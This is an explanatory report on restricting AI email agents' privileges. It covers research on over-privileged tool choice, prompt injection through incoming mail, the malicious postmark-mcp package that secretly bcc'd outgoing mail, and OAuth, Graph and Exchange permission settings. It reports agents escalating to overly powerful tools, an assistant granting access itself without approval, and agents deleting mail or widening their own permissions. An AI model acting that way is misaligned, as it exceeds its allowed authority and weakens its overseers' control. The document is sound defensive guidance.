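Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to fix over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the training targets harmful requests, and a request to enroll a student isn't harmful.

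A later test used a prompt that told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level before escalating. The prompt helped, but less so once calls had failed.

Further training worked better. The team first trained Qwen models on 1,994 examples of an agent reasoning about privilege and persisting with ordinary tools, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and receives a score. The model scored 1 if it finished with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 if it tried all of them before turning to a powerful one, and −1 if it escalated earlier, with small adjustments for length. The over-privileged rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B reached 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

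That is a real improvement, but the trained Qwen3-8B still chose overly powerful tools in more than a quarter of scenarios. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't retrain it this way.

### Making privilege visible

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a model choosing between tools rarely has any measure of how much authority each one takes. They propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission comes on a lease that expires, and uses part of a budget that refills over time. The model sees how much of the budget a permission will use before choosing, and can save some by giving the permission back early.

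The price per minute is:

Cost = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each extra permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction the agent has already touched of a forbidden combination: untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 with one of these three elements and 3 with two. The system refuses a request that would add the third, whatever budget remains.

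Suppose a coding assistant has to repair a public project and has already read comments from strangers. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public project adds a second element. If the assistant only reads for the first six minutes, it uses 9 units. Holding both permissions for the next six minutes uses about 84, because its repeated request raises the rate to about 14 units a minute. The total is about 93 units, compared with 240 if it had requested both permissions for twenty minutes at the start.

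Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and their simulation isn't evidence that a model would respond to the prices. The scheme is also a poor fit for a support inbox. The assistant reads strangers' email, looks up customer records and sends messages outside the company, so an ordinary ticket involves all three forbidden elements. The owner would have to approve exceptions, or a trusted component would have to clean the incoming text and pass it to a separate session.

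Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues used the same 544 scenarios and eight models to test the effect of showing each tool's privilege level without enforcing any limits. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". Over-privileged choices fell most for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. A note in the same format about response times didn't reduce them for any model, so the reductions came from the information about privilege.

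The labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool, though. Asked to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. It repeated the first call only when it had both the labels and the instruction from Yang and colleagues, and the repeated call succeeded.

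For this reason, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without any powerful tool is a better measure. These are the results for six of the eight models:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
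| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's low scores come mostly from caution. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The benchmark counts that as an incomplete task, but in a support inbox it just means Dana's ticket waits for an employee.

The instruction's effect on Qwen3-8B depends on the measure. It cut the model's over-privileged rate, which ignores later escalations, from 56.6% to 29.8%, close to what retraining achieved in Yang and colleagues' experiment. But the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 71.7% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% without the instruction. Yang and colleagues also used the over-privileged rate to measure retraining, so their result may also look better than it is.

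### Offering only the tools for the current step

The host can also change the list of tools as the task proceeds, rather than leave the choice to the model. AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), for example, restricts the tools an agent can see at each step.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a simple example of the same principle. An agent has to calculate a total and then email it. During the first step it has only a calculator, so an attacker who injects text at that point can't make it send anything.

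In the support inbox, the assistant would have only a reading tool while it opened Dana's message, then an order lookup, then the reply tool. If the message contained an injected instruction to forward twenty tickets, the assistant would read it while it had no sending tool. But the instruction would still be in the model's context when the reply tool became available. Filtering tools by step shortens the time in which an attack can work but doesn't rule one out, so the company still needs a reply tool that can't send to a stranger.

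If the model reads the email before deciding what the current step is, the attacker can influence that decision. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend writing the whole plan before the agent reads any outside text. An injection then can't add a step, but its text may still end up in an email the plan already included.

A fixed plan suits routine tickets better than unusual ones. If Dana's question about a late parcel turns out to involve a duplicate charge, the assistant may need a billing tool that the plan left out. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that tool restrictions in general require someone to write a comprehensive policy, and that an error in it can block legitimate work or create a new vulnerability. The sensible fallback is to pass the ticket to an employee, since giving the assistant the full tool list would undo the restriction.

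### A tool's description does not bind its code

A company chooses tools by their names and descriptions, but neither determines what the code does. *Trust No Tool* (2026) bases a benchmark on this gap, pairing harmless and malicious tools that have the same outward interface. A model or host cannot tell the two apart from their definitions.

The first known case of a malicious agent tool outside a laboratory involved email. On 25 September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package on the public code library npm, was copying users' outgoing email to its developer. The developer had taken code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name. His first fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put an address at giftshop.club in the "bcc" field of every message.

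None of the measures in this section would have stopped the tool from adding a hidden recipient. The company wanted a tool that sent email, and this one did. The model made an ordinary call with no hidden recipient, and the tool reported success as usual. A rule rejecting any call that used "bcc" would also have let the message through, because the tool's code added the extra address after that check.

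It isn't clear how much email the developer collected. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but calls its figures a guess. It counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that each of those 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package was removed, so the weekly figure can't have been 1,500 for long. The number of downloads also isn't the same as the number of working installations.

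Koi, which sells software that screens packages like this one, claims in its report that such servers bypass "every security control", including email gateways. But Koi also advises victims to search their email logs for the giftshop.club address. If the logs recorded that address, a recipient check at the mail provider, the next layer after the tool's code, could have blocked email to it.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but it remained on computers where it was already installed. Companies can protect themselves from a bad update by pinning the exact version they use and reading the changes before updating. A company that had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have avoided the copying. One that first installed the package after 17 September could have avoided it only by noticing that the publisher wasn't Postmark or by reading the code and finding the added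 line, line 231.

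## What the mail credential allows

The postmark-mcp package could copy users' email because its code ran with a credential that let it send to any address. A credential's limits still hold after an attacker has fooled the model and the host's own rules have failed, but for email those limits are loose. Gmail and Microsoft 365 let a company at least partly separate reading from sending, but neither has a mail permission that restricts whom the agent can write to.

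### How an OAuth grant works

Most agents get their mail credential through OAuth, the standard by which a user grants an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. For the support assistant, the grant goes like this:

1. The developer registers the assistant with the mail provider and declares its scopes, which are the types of access it will request.
2. The host sends an employee who controls the support mailbox to the provider's sign-in page, along with the list of scopes.
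3. The employee signs in there, so the host never handles the password, and the provider shows a consent screen describing each scope.
4. If the employee agrees, the provider sends the host a one-time code.
5. The host exchanges the code, with proof of its own identity, for an access token. It usually gets a refresh token too.
6. The mail tool attaches the access token to every call, and the provider checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the action.
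7. When the access token expires, typically after about an hour, the host uses the refresh token to get another one without asking anybody.

The employee consents once to a type of action, perhaps months before an email goes wrong. Accepting "Send email on your behalf", Google's description of its sending scope, covers every email the assistant will ever send from that account. The refresh token keeps this access active in the background. Microsoft describes the matching permission, offline_access, as letting an app use the data "even when users are not currently using the app".

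The model doesn't need to see the token, because the host can attach it after the model has written the call. Hiding the token matters most when the agent has a shell, because an agent that can read the token from a file can skip the mail tool and call the provider directly. It can then do anything the token's scopes allow, regardless of which tools the host offered it.

### Gmail's scopes

Google publishes more than a dozen scopes for Gmail. These five matter most for an agent that handles mail:

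| Scope | Read | Write drafts | Send | Delete | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| readonly | Yes | No | No | No | Restricted |
| send | No | No | Yes | No | Sensitive |
| compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only | Restricted |
| modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash | Restricted |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently | Restricted |

Gmail has no draft-only scope, so any scope that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send. Google requires compose, modify or full access to send an existing draft, according to its *Method* reference, and one of the same three to create a draft. Companies therefore can't rely on scopes alone to enforce what is probably their most common email precaution, having the agent draft and a person send.

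Google's own tool for agents has the same problem. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes create_draft, a tool that saves a message in the user's account and returns its ID. A company could give its assistant this tool and nothing else that writes email. The model would then have no way to send a message, but the token behind the tool would still allow sending. If a thief copied the token, or the developer later added a sending tool, Gmail would accept a call to send mail.

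One way around this is to keep the drafts out of Gmail. The assistant gets a read-only token and saves its proposed reply in the helpdesk software. A separate program holds the sending token and uses it only after an employee approves the reply. The assistant then can't send through Gmail's API even if it ignores its instructions.

Google classifies scopes by how much user data they expose, not by how much harm an agent could do with them. A "sensitive" scope gives access to specific user data and requires the developer to pass an extra verification. A "restricted" scope gives wide access, and a developer who stores or transmits the data on servers must also go through a security assessment. Sending counts as less serious than reading because it reveals nothing in the mailbox to the application. This is a reasonable way to protect the account holder's privacy, but it gives little weight to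 the people who receive the email.

The categories also give developers a reason to build the riskier tool. In *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a forum thread about the integration platform Pipedream, a user asked for an action that would save an email as a draft instead of sending it. The reply was that Pipedream's approved scopes allowed it to send email but not to create drafts, because the compose scope is restricted. Integration platforms can also request more access than a user needs, as a user of the automation tool n8n complained in the community thread *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*.

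Google's *Restricted Scopes* list requires full access, the broadest scope, for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols that desktop mail programs use. A developer who builds a mail tool on a standard IMAP library, perhaps because it works with every provider, therefore gives the agent the power to permanently delete the whole mailbox. The same tool built on Gmail's own interface could work with only the readonly and send scopes.

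### Microsoft's mail permissions

Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, divides mail permissions differently from Gmail. Mail.Read lets an application read email, and Mail.ReadBasic does the same but excludes message bodies and attachments. Mail.ReadWrite lets it create, read, update and delete email, but Microsoft notes that this "does not include permission to send mail," which requires Mail.Send. A company on Microsoft 365 can therefore let an assistant draft email without letting it send any, which Gmail's scopes don't allow.

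The drawback is that Mail.ReadWrite also allows deletion. An assistant with this permission can't email a stranger, but it can delete messages from the support inbox, as OpenClaw did with the Meta researcher's mail. For a company that backs up its mailbox, that is likely a better risk than letting the assistant email strangers.

| The agent's job | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize incoming mail | readonly | Mail.Read |
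| Send notices without reading mail | send | Mail.Send |
| Read mail and write drafts | readonly and compose, which can also send | Mail.ReadWrite, which can also delete |
| Read mail and answer it | readonly and send | Mail.Read and Mail.Send |
| Answer only people who have written in | No such scope | No such permission |

The last row of the table reflects how the permissions are defined. Microsoft explains in its overview that the name of a Graph permission consists of a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. The constraint, such as "All", "Shared" or "OwnedBy", determines which of the organization's data the application can reach. A recipient isn't part of that data, so the scheme has no way to specify one. Google's descriptions of its scopes don't mention recipients either.

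Permissions over settings need as much care as permissions over mail. Microsoft says MailboxSettings.ReadWrite doesn't include permission to send mail, but a mailbox's settings include its automatic reply. An agent that can change the reply can write a message that Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, will send to everyone who emails the support inbox. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has the authority to send mail without having permission to send it. Gmail's settings.basic scope similarly covers mail filters, so neither permission belongs in an assistant that only answers tickets.

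### Acting for one user or for the whole organization

What a Graph permission allows depends on how the company grants it. With a delegated permission, the application acts for a signed-in user and can't access anything that user couldn't. In Microsoft's example, Tom's application has permission to read all files, but it can read only the files Tom could already open. With an application permission, the application acts under its own identity with nobody signed in, and the same permission covers every file in the organization.

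The delegated form of Mail.Send lets the assistant send from the mailbox of the employee who signed in. A support inbox is often a shared mailbox that belongs to no single person, in which case the application needs a related permission, Mail.Send.Shared, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*. The application form of Mail.Send lets the assistant send as any user. A company that grants this form so that the assistant can answer Dana at three in the morning also lets it email the bank as the finance director.

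This is an easy mistake to make because the application form works without anyone signing in, and one approval covers every mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* describes administrators under time pressure who grant it to scripts without limiting which mailboxes the scripts can use. Google's counterpart, domain-wide delegation, lets a program act as any user in a company's Workspace within the scopes an administrator has approved.

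Microsoft restricts who can grant these permissions. Only two types of senior administrator can consent to an application permission. Users can often consent to delegated permissions for their own data, unless their organization's policy forbids it. Organizations on Microsoft's recommended setting use a consent policy that Microsoft manages. Since late 2025, that policy has also stopped users from consenting to Outlook mail permissions, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Employees in those organizations need an administrator to connect a new assistant to a work mailbox.

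### Restricting an application to one mailbox

An administrator can narrow application permissions with a feature that Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes. It ties together an application, a role such as "Application Mail.Send", and a scope, which here means a set of mailboxes. For the support assistant, the commands would look like this, with OBJECT_ID and APP_ID standing for the application's two identifiers:

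```
New-ManagementScope -Name "Support only"
  -RecipientRestrictionFilter "displayName -eq 'Support Inbox'"

New-ServicePrincipal -AppId APP_ID -ObjectId OBJECT_ID
  -DisplayName "Support assistant"

New-ManagementRoleAssignment -App OBJECT_ID
  -Role "Application Mail.Send" -CustomResourceScope "Support only"

Test-ServicePrincipalAuthorization -Identity OBJECT_ID
  -Resource "Finance Director"
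```

The first command defines the scope. Its filter selects the mailboxes the assistant can send from and doesn't limit whom it can send to. The command uses the word "Recipient" because Exchange calls any mailbox a recipient. A filter on the display name would also match a second mailbox with the same name, so Office 365 for IT Pros recommends running the filter by itself first to see what it returns.

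The next command creates a service principal, the record of an application inside an organization, in Exchange. It points to the one the application already has in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Administrators must copy the two identifiers from Entra's enterprise applications page, because the app registrations page shows different values. The third command assigns the role to the application within the chosen scope. If the assistant also reads mail through Graph, it needs another assignment for "Application Mail.Read" with the same scope.

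The test should return False in the InScope column, meaning that the assignment doesn't extend to the finance director's mailbox. If the administrator leaves out the mailbox, the column reads "Not Run" and the test has checked no particular mailbox. The test also ignores permissions granted separately in Entra, so an assistant that got the unrestricted Mail.Send permission during a pilot could pass and still be able to send as the finance director.

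### Grants that add up

That can happen because Exchange and Entra grant access independently, and the application gets the union of the two. A narrow grant in Exchange does not limit a broad one in Entra, though administrators who think of a scope as a restriction may expect it to.

Microsoft works through an extreme case. An application has Mail.Read in Entra, and an older type of rule, an application access policy, limits that grant to a group containing mailbox A. An administrator then grants Mail.Read again in Exchange, with a scope that includes every mailbox except A. The application can now read:

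{A} ∪ (all mailboxes − {A}) = all mailboxes

As with routes, a second grant can only add to what the agent can do. The Exchange grant leaves out mailbox A but doesn't deny access to it, and the other grant allows that access. Someone reading the Exchange grant alone could wrongly conclude that it protects A.

The union applies separately to each permission on each mailbox, so a permission granted on one mailbox doesn't extend to another. In another of Microsoft's examples, an application can read mail in mailbox A and calendars in mailbox B. A call that needs both permissions on one mailbox fails for A and for B, because the application has only one of them on each.

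The company with the support inbox should therefore remove the assistant's Mail.Send and Mail.Read permissions in Entra once the Exchange assignments exist. Microsoft tells organizations moving from the older access policies to create the scope, the pointer and the assignment, then remove the Entra consent, and delete the old policy last. If the administrator deleted the policy before removing the Entra consent, the application could access every mailbox until someone removed the consent.

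Changes also take time to apply. Exchange keeps a temporary copy of an application's permissions. It resets the copy after 30 minutes if the application makes no calls, but may keep it for up to two hours if the application is active. Office 365 for IT Pros says a new assignment works immediately. That may well be true when Exchange has no copy for the application yet, but an administrator narrowing a busy assistant's access should plan on Microsoft's two-hour figure. An assistant that sends an email every ten seconds would send 720 in that time. The test command skips the temporary copy, so it can report the new restriction while the assistant still has its old permissions.

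### Controls in the mail system

No scope restricts recipients, so a company that wants the provider to enforce a recipient limit has to set it in the mail system. Exchange administrators can write mail flow rules that reject messages from a given account to outside addresses, with exceptions for listed domains. Google Workspace has a comparable setting that restricts delivery to approved addresses and domains. An assistant that only emails employees could be limited to the company's own domain. A fixed list doesn't suit the support inbox, where new customers write from new domains.

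Limits on volume are available to any company, because providers impose them anyway. These are the main figures for Exchange Online:

| Limit | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in 24 hours | 10,000 | One mailbox |
| Recipients on one message | Up to 1,000, adjustable | One mailbox |
| External recipients in 24 hours | 500 × n^0.7 + 9,500 | A company with n paid email licenses |
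| External recipients in 24 hours, trial accounts | 5,000 | The whole organization |

The two figures for a single mailbox are Microsoft's published limits, as relayed by the email vendor Palisade. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the limits for a whole organization. Microsoft began enforcing the organization limits in April 2025 for organizations with up to 500 licenses, and as of December 2025 it had paused the rollout to larger ones.

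A single mailbox can still send to 10,000 outside addresses in a day if the organization's total allows it. Some guides may also mention a limit of 2,000 external recipients per mailbox, but Microsoft dropped its plan for that limit in January 2026 after customers complained (*Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit*, 2026). *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* had given starting dates in April and October 2026.

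These limits are far too high to contain an agent. A support inbox that answers 200 tickets a day could send fifty times its normal volume before reaching the mailbox limit. The AI Village agents sent roughly 300 emails over two weeks, which would have been far below it. Microsoft says it sets service limits to prevent misuse of its resources and keep the service available. They do little to protect a stranger from an unwanted email.

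Exchange's sending limits can also make an agent's mistake worse for the company. A company with 25 licenses can send to 14,259 external recipients a day in total, and the assistant's mailbox alone could use 70% of that. Once the company passes its total, Exchange rejects further outside email from all of its employees until the count for the previous 24 hours falls below the limit. Every message to the same recipient counts, so a thousand messages to one customer use up a thousand of the total.

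An administrator can set tighter limits for a particular account. Exchange's outbound spam policies include hourly and daily caps on the number of recipients. A cap of 300 a day would leave the support assistant enough room for a busy day but stop it fairly early if it began sending mail uncontrollably. The administrator can also limit each message to one recipient. The assistant could then answer Dana, but Exchange would reject a message that also carried a hidden bcc address, because it would have two recipients. Automatic replies, however, don't count toward the organization's total, so an agent that can edit the reply text could reach many people that way.

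### Why scopes don't limit a browser

The AI Village agents sent their email by clicking through Gmail in a browser, so no OAuth scope applied. When someone logs in to webmail, the provider gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the logged-in account. The session allows whatever the account holder can do there, including sending, deleting and changing settings. If a company restricted an assistant's token to read-only access, the assistant could still send email from an open webmail tab.

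Of the controls in this section, only those in the mail system still work in this case, because the company's webmail and the email tool send through the same outgoing server.

Mail-system rules apply to everyone who uses the account. If three employees share the support mailbox with the assistant, a cap of 300 recipients covers all four, and a rule against outside domains would also stop the employees from writing to the courier. The company can avoid this by giving the assistant its own account.

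### The user's credential or the agent's own

Many agents run on the credential of the employee who set them up. This is easy, and a delegated permission at least limits the agent to what that employee can do. But the employee may be able to do much more than the agent's task requires. The mail logs also record the agent's actions under the employee's name, and the agent stops working if the employee leaves and the company closes the account.

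Letting an agent borrow a powerful account is worse. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant meant to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Vuppala warns that when an agent runs on a shared administrator account, a grant like this looks legitimate, and the log doesn't show who wanted it or whether anyone approved it.

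Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. Microsoft Entra has a type of identity for agents, and Microsoft blocks these identities from holding the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, and permissions such as control of all user accounts. Administrators can't override the block. An agent can still receive a delegated permission like Mail.Read if the user consents, because that permission covers only the user's own data.

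Microsoft's list of permissions blocked for agents includes reading all files and all chats, but not Mail.Send or Mail.ReadWrite. Going by the list, an administrator could still give an agent identity the application form of Mail.Send, which covers every mailbox in the company. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's general statement that agents can't have write access across an organization, so a company shouldn't rely on the platform to block it. Microsoft's documentation for agents points to Exchange roles as the way to give an agent access to one mailbox or a few.

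A more serious gap is that the list of roles an agent may hold includes Exchange Administrator, the Entra role a person needs to assign the Exchange permissions described above. An agent with this role could give itself access to more mailboxes, much as Amp could add commands to its own list of permitted ones. No support assistant needs the role, but an agent that helps the IT department manage mailboxes might get it.

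### Credentials for a single task

A separate identity makes it clear who sent an email, but it can have permissions as broad as a person's. Companies can limit those permissions by giving the agent extra authority only while a task requires it, though temporary access tends to become permanent if nothing makes it expire. Microsoft advises keeping the identity stable and letting its additional roles and tokens expire, so that the agent returns to a minimal role when the work ends.

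Short-lived tokens help mainly against theft. If an attacker copies an access token that lasts five minutes, it's useless five minutes later. The benefit disappears if the refresh token is stored beside it, since the attacker can use the refresh token to get new access tokens. The refresh token therefore belongs in a separate service that the agent can't read. A short lifetime does little against prompt injection, because the assistant needs a valid token when it answers Dana's email, which is also when hidden text in her email would take effect.

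OAuth has an extension, Token Exchange, for agents that act for somebody else. The agent presents the user's token with its own, and the authorization server issues a new token that names both. In Vuppala's example, an employee named Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The application can identify from the new token that the assistant made the call on Emily's behalf, and can refuse an action it would have allowed Emily to take herself.

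The new token can also have fewer scopes than the original, which is useful when an agent passes work to a sub-agent. Suppose the support assistant has permission to read and send, and asks a second agent to summarize a customer's long correspondence. It can exchange its token for one that only reads. The rule to enforce is:

Sub-agent's scopes ⊆ main agent's scopes ∩ scopes the subtask needs

Token Exchange makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the authorization server's policy determines which tokens it issues. The scopes are also coarse. A token with Mail.Read gives access to the whole mailbox, but the summary needs only one customer's messages. The main agent could instead pass the text of those messages to the sub-agent without giving it a mail credential. Some platforms make it easier to spread broad access than to narrow it. In Entra, an administrator can attach permissions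 to a blueprint, a template for agents, and every agent created from it inherits them. This saves repeated approvals, but a permission that one agent needed goes to all of them. Permissions that look reasonable individually can also be dangerous in combination.

Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, comes closest to what the support inbox needs. Instead of naming a broad scope, the application sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For Dana's ticket it might be:

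```
{
  "type": "support_reply",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "ticket-4182",
  "recipient": "dana@example.com"
}
```

A token with this description attached could restrict who receives the message, which no Gmail scope or Graph permission does. But the extension only supplies a format. The service that receives the token has to interpret "support_reply" and check the message against it, and the published mail permissions of Google and Microsoft include no such check. The company would have to run its own small service in front of the mail provider. That service would hold the real sending token, compare each message with the description and forward only those that match. Vuppala adds that the organization, not either extension, decides what a user may delegate.

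In his design, the authority for a request also works only once and expires if unused. If the connection fails and the agent repeats an identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of filing a second request. The same design for email would have helped with the OpenClaw agent that kept answering the same messages. Each incoming message would authorize one reply, and the service would refuse another attempt whether or not the agent had a record of answering.

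### Revocation

Taking the credential back when something goes wrong can involve several steps. Revoking the refresh token stops the host from getting new access tokens, but an access token it already has may keep working until it expires. Removing an Exchange role may not take effect for up to two hours. Neither step closes a webmail session in a browser, so an administrator has to sign the account out separately. The quickest way to stop email on every route through the company's server is probably to block the assistant's account from sending, and then revoke its tokens, roles and sessions.

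Revoking an assistant's access is much easier if it has its own identity. If it runs on an employee's account, blocking the account also stops the employee's email. If several agents share one secret, the company has to replace it for all of them and may not know which one misbehaved. Microsoft recommends practicing revocation in advance by disabling the identity, replacing its credentials, and checking that the shutdown invalidates its tokens. With an Exchange assignment, deleting the application's service principal in Entra also deletes its pointer and role assignments in Exchange.

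Revocation doesn't undo what the agent did with its access. The agent can still hold copies of mail it read, which may be how Instinct could summarize a disconnected inbox. Changes to the mailbox also remain. If the agent had permission to edit settings and an attacker had it create a forwarding rule, the mail system would keep applying that rule after the agent's last token expired. Someone has to check the mailbox for new rules and automatic replies and delete them by hand.

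## What platforms allow by default, and how to configure them

A mail credential sets the outer limit on what an agent can do to a mailbox. Inside that limit the platform's own settings apply, and they stay at whatever the provider chose until somebody changes them. People tend to talk about a platform's "default permissions" as though there were one switch, but the support assistant depends on at least four separate defaults:

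- Availability: whether the host offers the model a tool for sending email.
- Approval: whether a message waits until a person agrees to it.
- Scopes: what access the platform requests from the mail provider when somebody connects the mailbox.
- Identity: whose account the assistant acts through.

A platform can be strict about approvals but loose about the access it requests. In an ordinary chat, Anthropic's assistant Claude asks by default before it sends an email through Gmail. But Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explained in late November 2026 that the Google consent screen a user accepts when connecting Gmail already mentions sending. Someone who checked only the approval setting would call the product cautious, while the consent screen alone would suggest that it can email anybody.

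### Which tools are available at the start

A person with their own Claude account can connect Gmail without asking anyone. On the Team and Enterprise plans, which companies buy, an owner has to enable the connector first, and each employee then has to sign in to Google before Claude can reach their mailbox.

Once connected, the connector offers many more tools than most tasks need. Its entry in a public directory, Anthropic's *Gmail*, listed 24 tools on 3 December 2026. Judging by their names, six are read-only. The other 18 include send_message, reply, forward, trash_thread and create_filter. The support assistant needed about four tools, none of which could write to an address the model chose.

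On 1 December, an Anthropic setup guide still described this connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify email. Anthropic's support page, the tool list and the press coverage all contradict the guide, so it is almost certainly out of date. A company that relied on the guide would conclude that it had nothing to configure. Sources also differ on who can use the connector. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, reported that sending was limited to paid plans, while Anthropic's support page offers the connector to all users.

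OpenAI calls its connections to outside services "apps" and packages them with instructions in "plugins". Apps are on by default on ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. On Enterprise and Edu, the plans for large organizations and universities, the default changed during 2026. In July, the Malay version of OpenAI's administrator guide, *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, stated that every plugin and app was off until an administrator enabled it. By 2 December, the English version, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, stated that new workspaces started with "a selected set of apps enabled".

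ChatGPT Enterprise used to have all plugins and apps off by default. New workspaces, except Healthcare ones, now start with a selected set turned on, while existing workspaces kept their settings. Plugins and apps that OpenAI adds later generally stay off until an administrator turns them on. The guide doesn't list the apps in the selected set, so the administrator of a new workspace has to check whether it includes an email app. Even if it does, the app can't read any mail until somebody connects an account.

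### What happens when the agent tries to send

Each of Claude's tools can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, tools that only read start at "Always allow", and tools that write or delete start at "Needs approval". By default, Claude can therefore search the whole support inbox without asking, but it must get consent before replying to Dana. Schoon also reports that asking is the default, so his headline describes an option users can choose.

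The exception to that default is Auto mode, in which Claude can send, reply and forward without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve each send can switch to Manual mode, or set the tool to "Always ask" where that option exists.

Auto mode is the default in some products but not others. Anthropic makes it the starting mode in the Chrome extension's side panel for Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. A user who has learned in an ordinary chat that Claude always asks before sending could find that it doesn't always ask in the side panel. The extension has a third mode, Skip, in which Claude doesn't ask and no automated check runs either.

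ChatGPT's approval settings apply to an app or an account, with no separate value for each tool. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four:

| Setting | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if low-risk | Runs if low-risk; otherwise may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs |

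ChatGPT's default setting is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review, so by default ChatGPT will probably ask before it answers Dana. This isn't certain, because OpenAI only says "may", and some requests are refused without a prompt. With OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, the default is that the user approves both the text and the recipients before a message is sent. An administrator who wants the same certainty for email should choose "Allow read actions", which makes ChatGPT ask before any change.

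The standard menus for a whole account or workspace don't include "Allow all actions", though some individual apps offer it. OpenAI also leaves the "Always allow" button off the approval prompts that company members see for app actions, so an employee tired of approving replies can't turn off all later prompts with one click.

These settings cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Workspace agents, which a team builds and shares, follow approval settings chosen by the person who built them, within the limits of workspace policy. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for Teams* reports that actions such as sending email require human approval by default. Still, an agent's settings may not match the "Always ask" rule an administrator has set for conversations, so if the support assistant is a workspace agent, someone has to check that agent's own settings.

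### Which scopes the platform requests

Two platforms with the same active tools can hold tokens with very different permissions. OpenAI says ChatGPT requests the Google scopes that the enabled actions need. If an administrator turns off sending before anyone connects Gmail, the consent request should be narrower. But if drafts stay on, the token would still permit sending, because Gmail has no draft-only scope.

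The Gmail connector from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, requests a fixed list of seven scopes, including full access to the mailbox. According to Writer's setup instructions, users grant all seven even if their company has disabled some of the tools. The token can therefore permanently erase the mailbox even when the delete tool is turned off.

The user who complained about n8n, the workflow tool, described the same mismatch. They needed Gmail only for sending, but Google's review of the project also detected scopes for reading, modifying and composing mail, and for full access. The user had configured none of these and suspected n8n's built-in handling of Gmail credentials. Nobody on n8n Community confirmed that or offered a fix before the thread closed. Anyone can check for the same problem by reading the consent screen before accepting it.

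The order of these steps matters because if an administrator disables sending in ChatGPT after employees have connected their mailboxes, the existing consent stays in place at Google. To narrow the token itself, employees would have to disconnect and reconnect their mailboxes, and perhaps remove the old grant in their Google accounts.

For Microsoft 365, the administrator approves access for the whole organization on one screen and can only accept or cancel the complete request. To leave out Mail.Send, the administrator must first return to ChatGPT and turn off every action that requires it, including any in other Microsoft apps that share the request.

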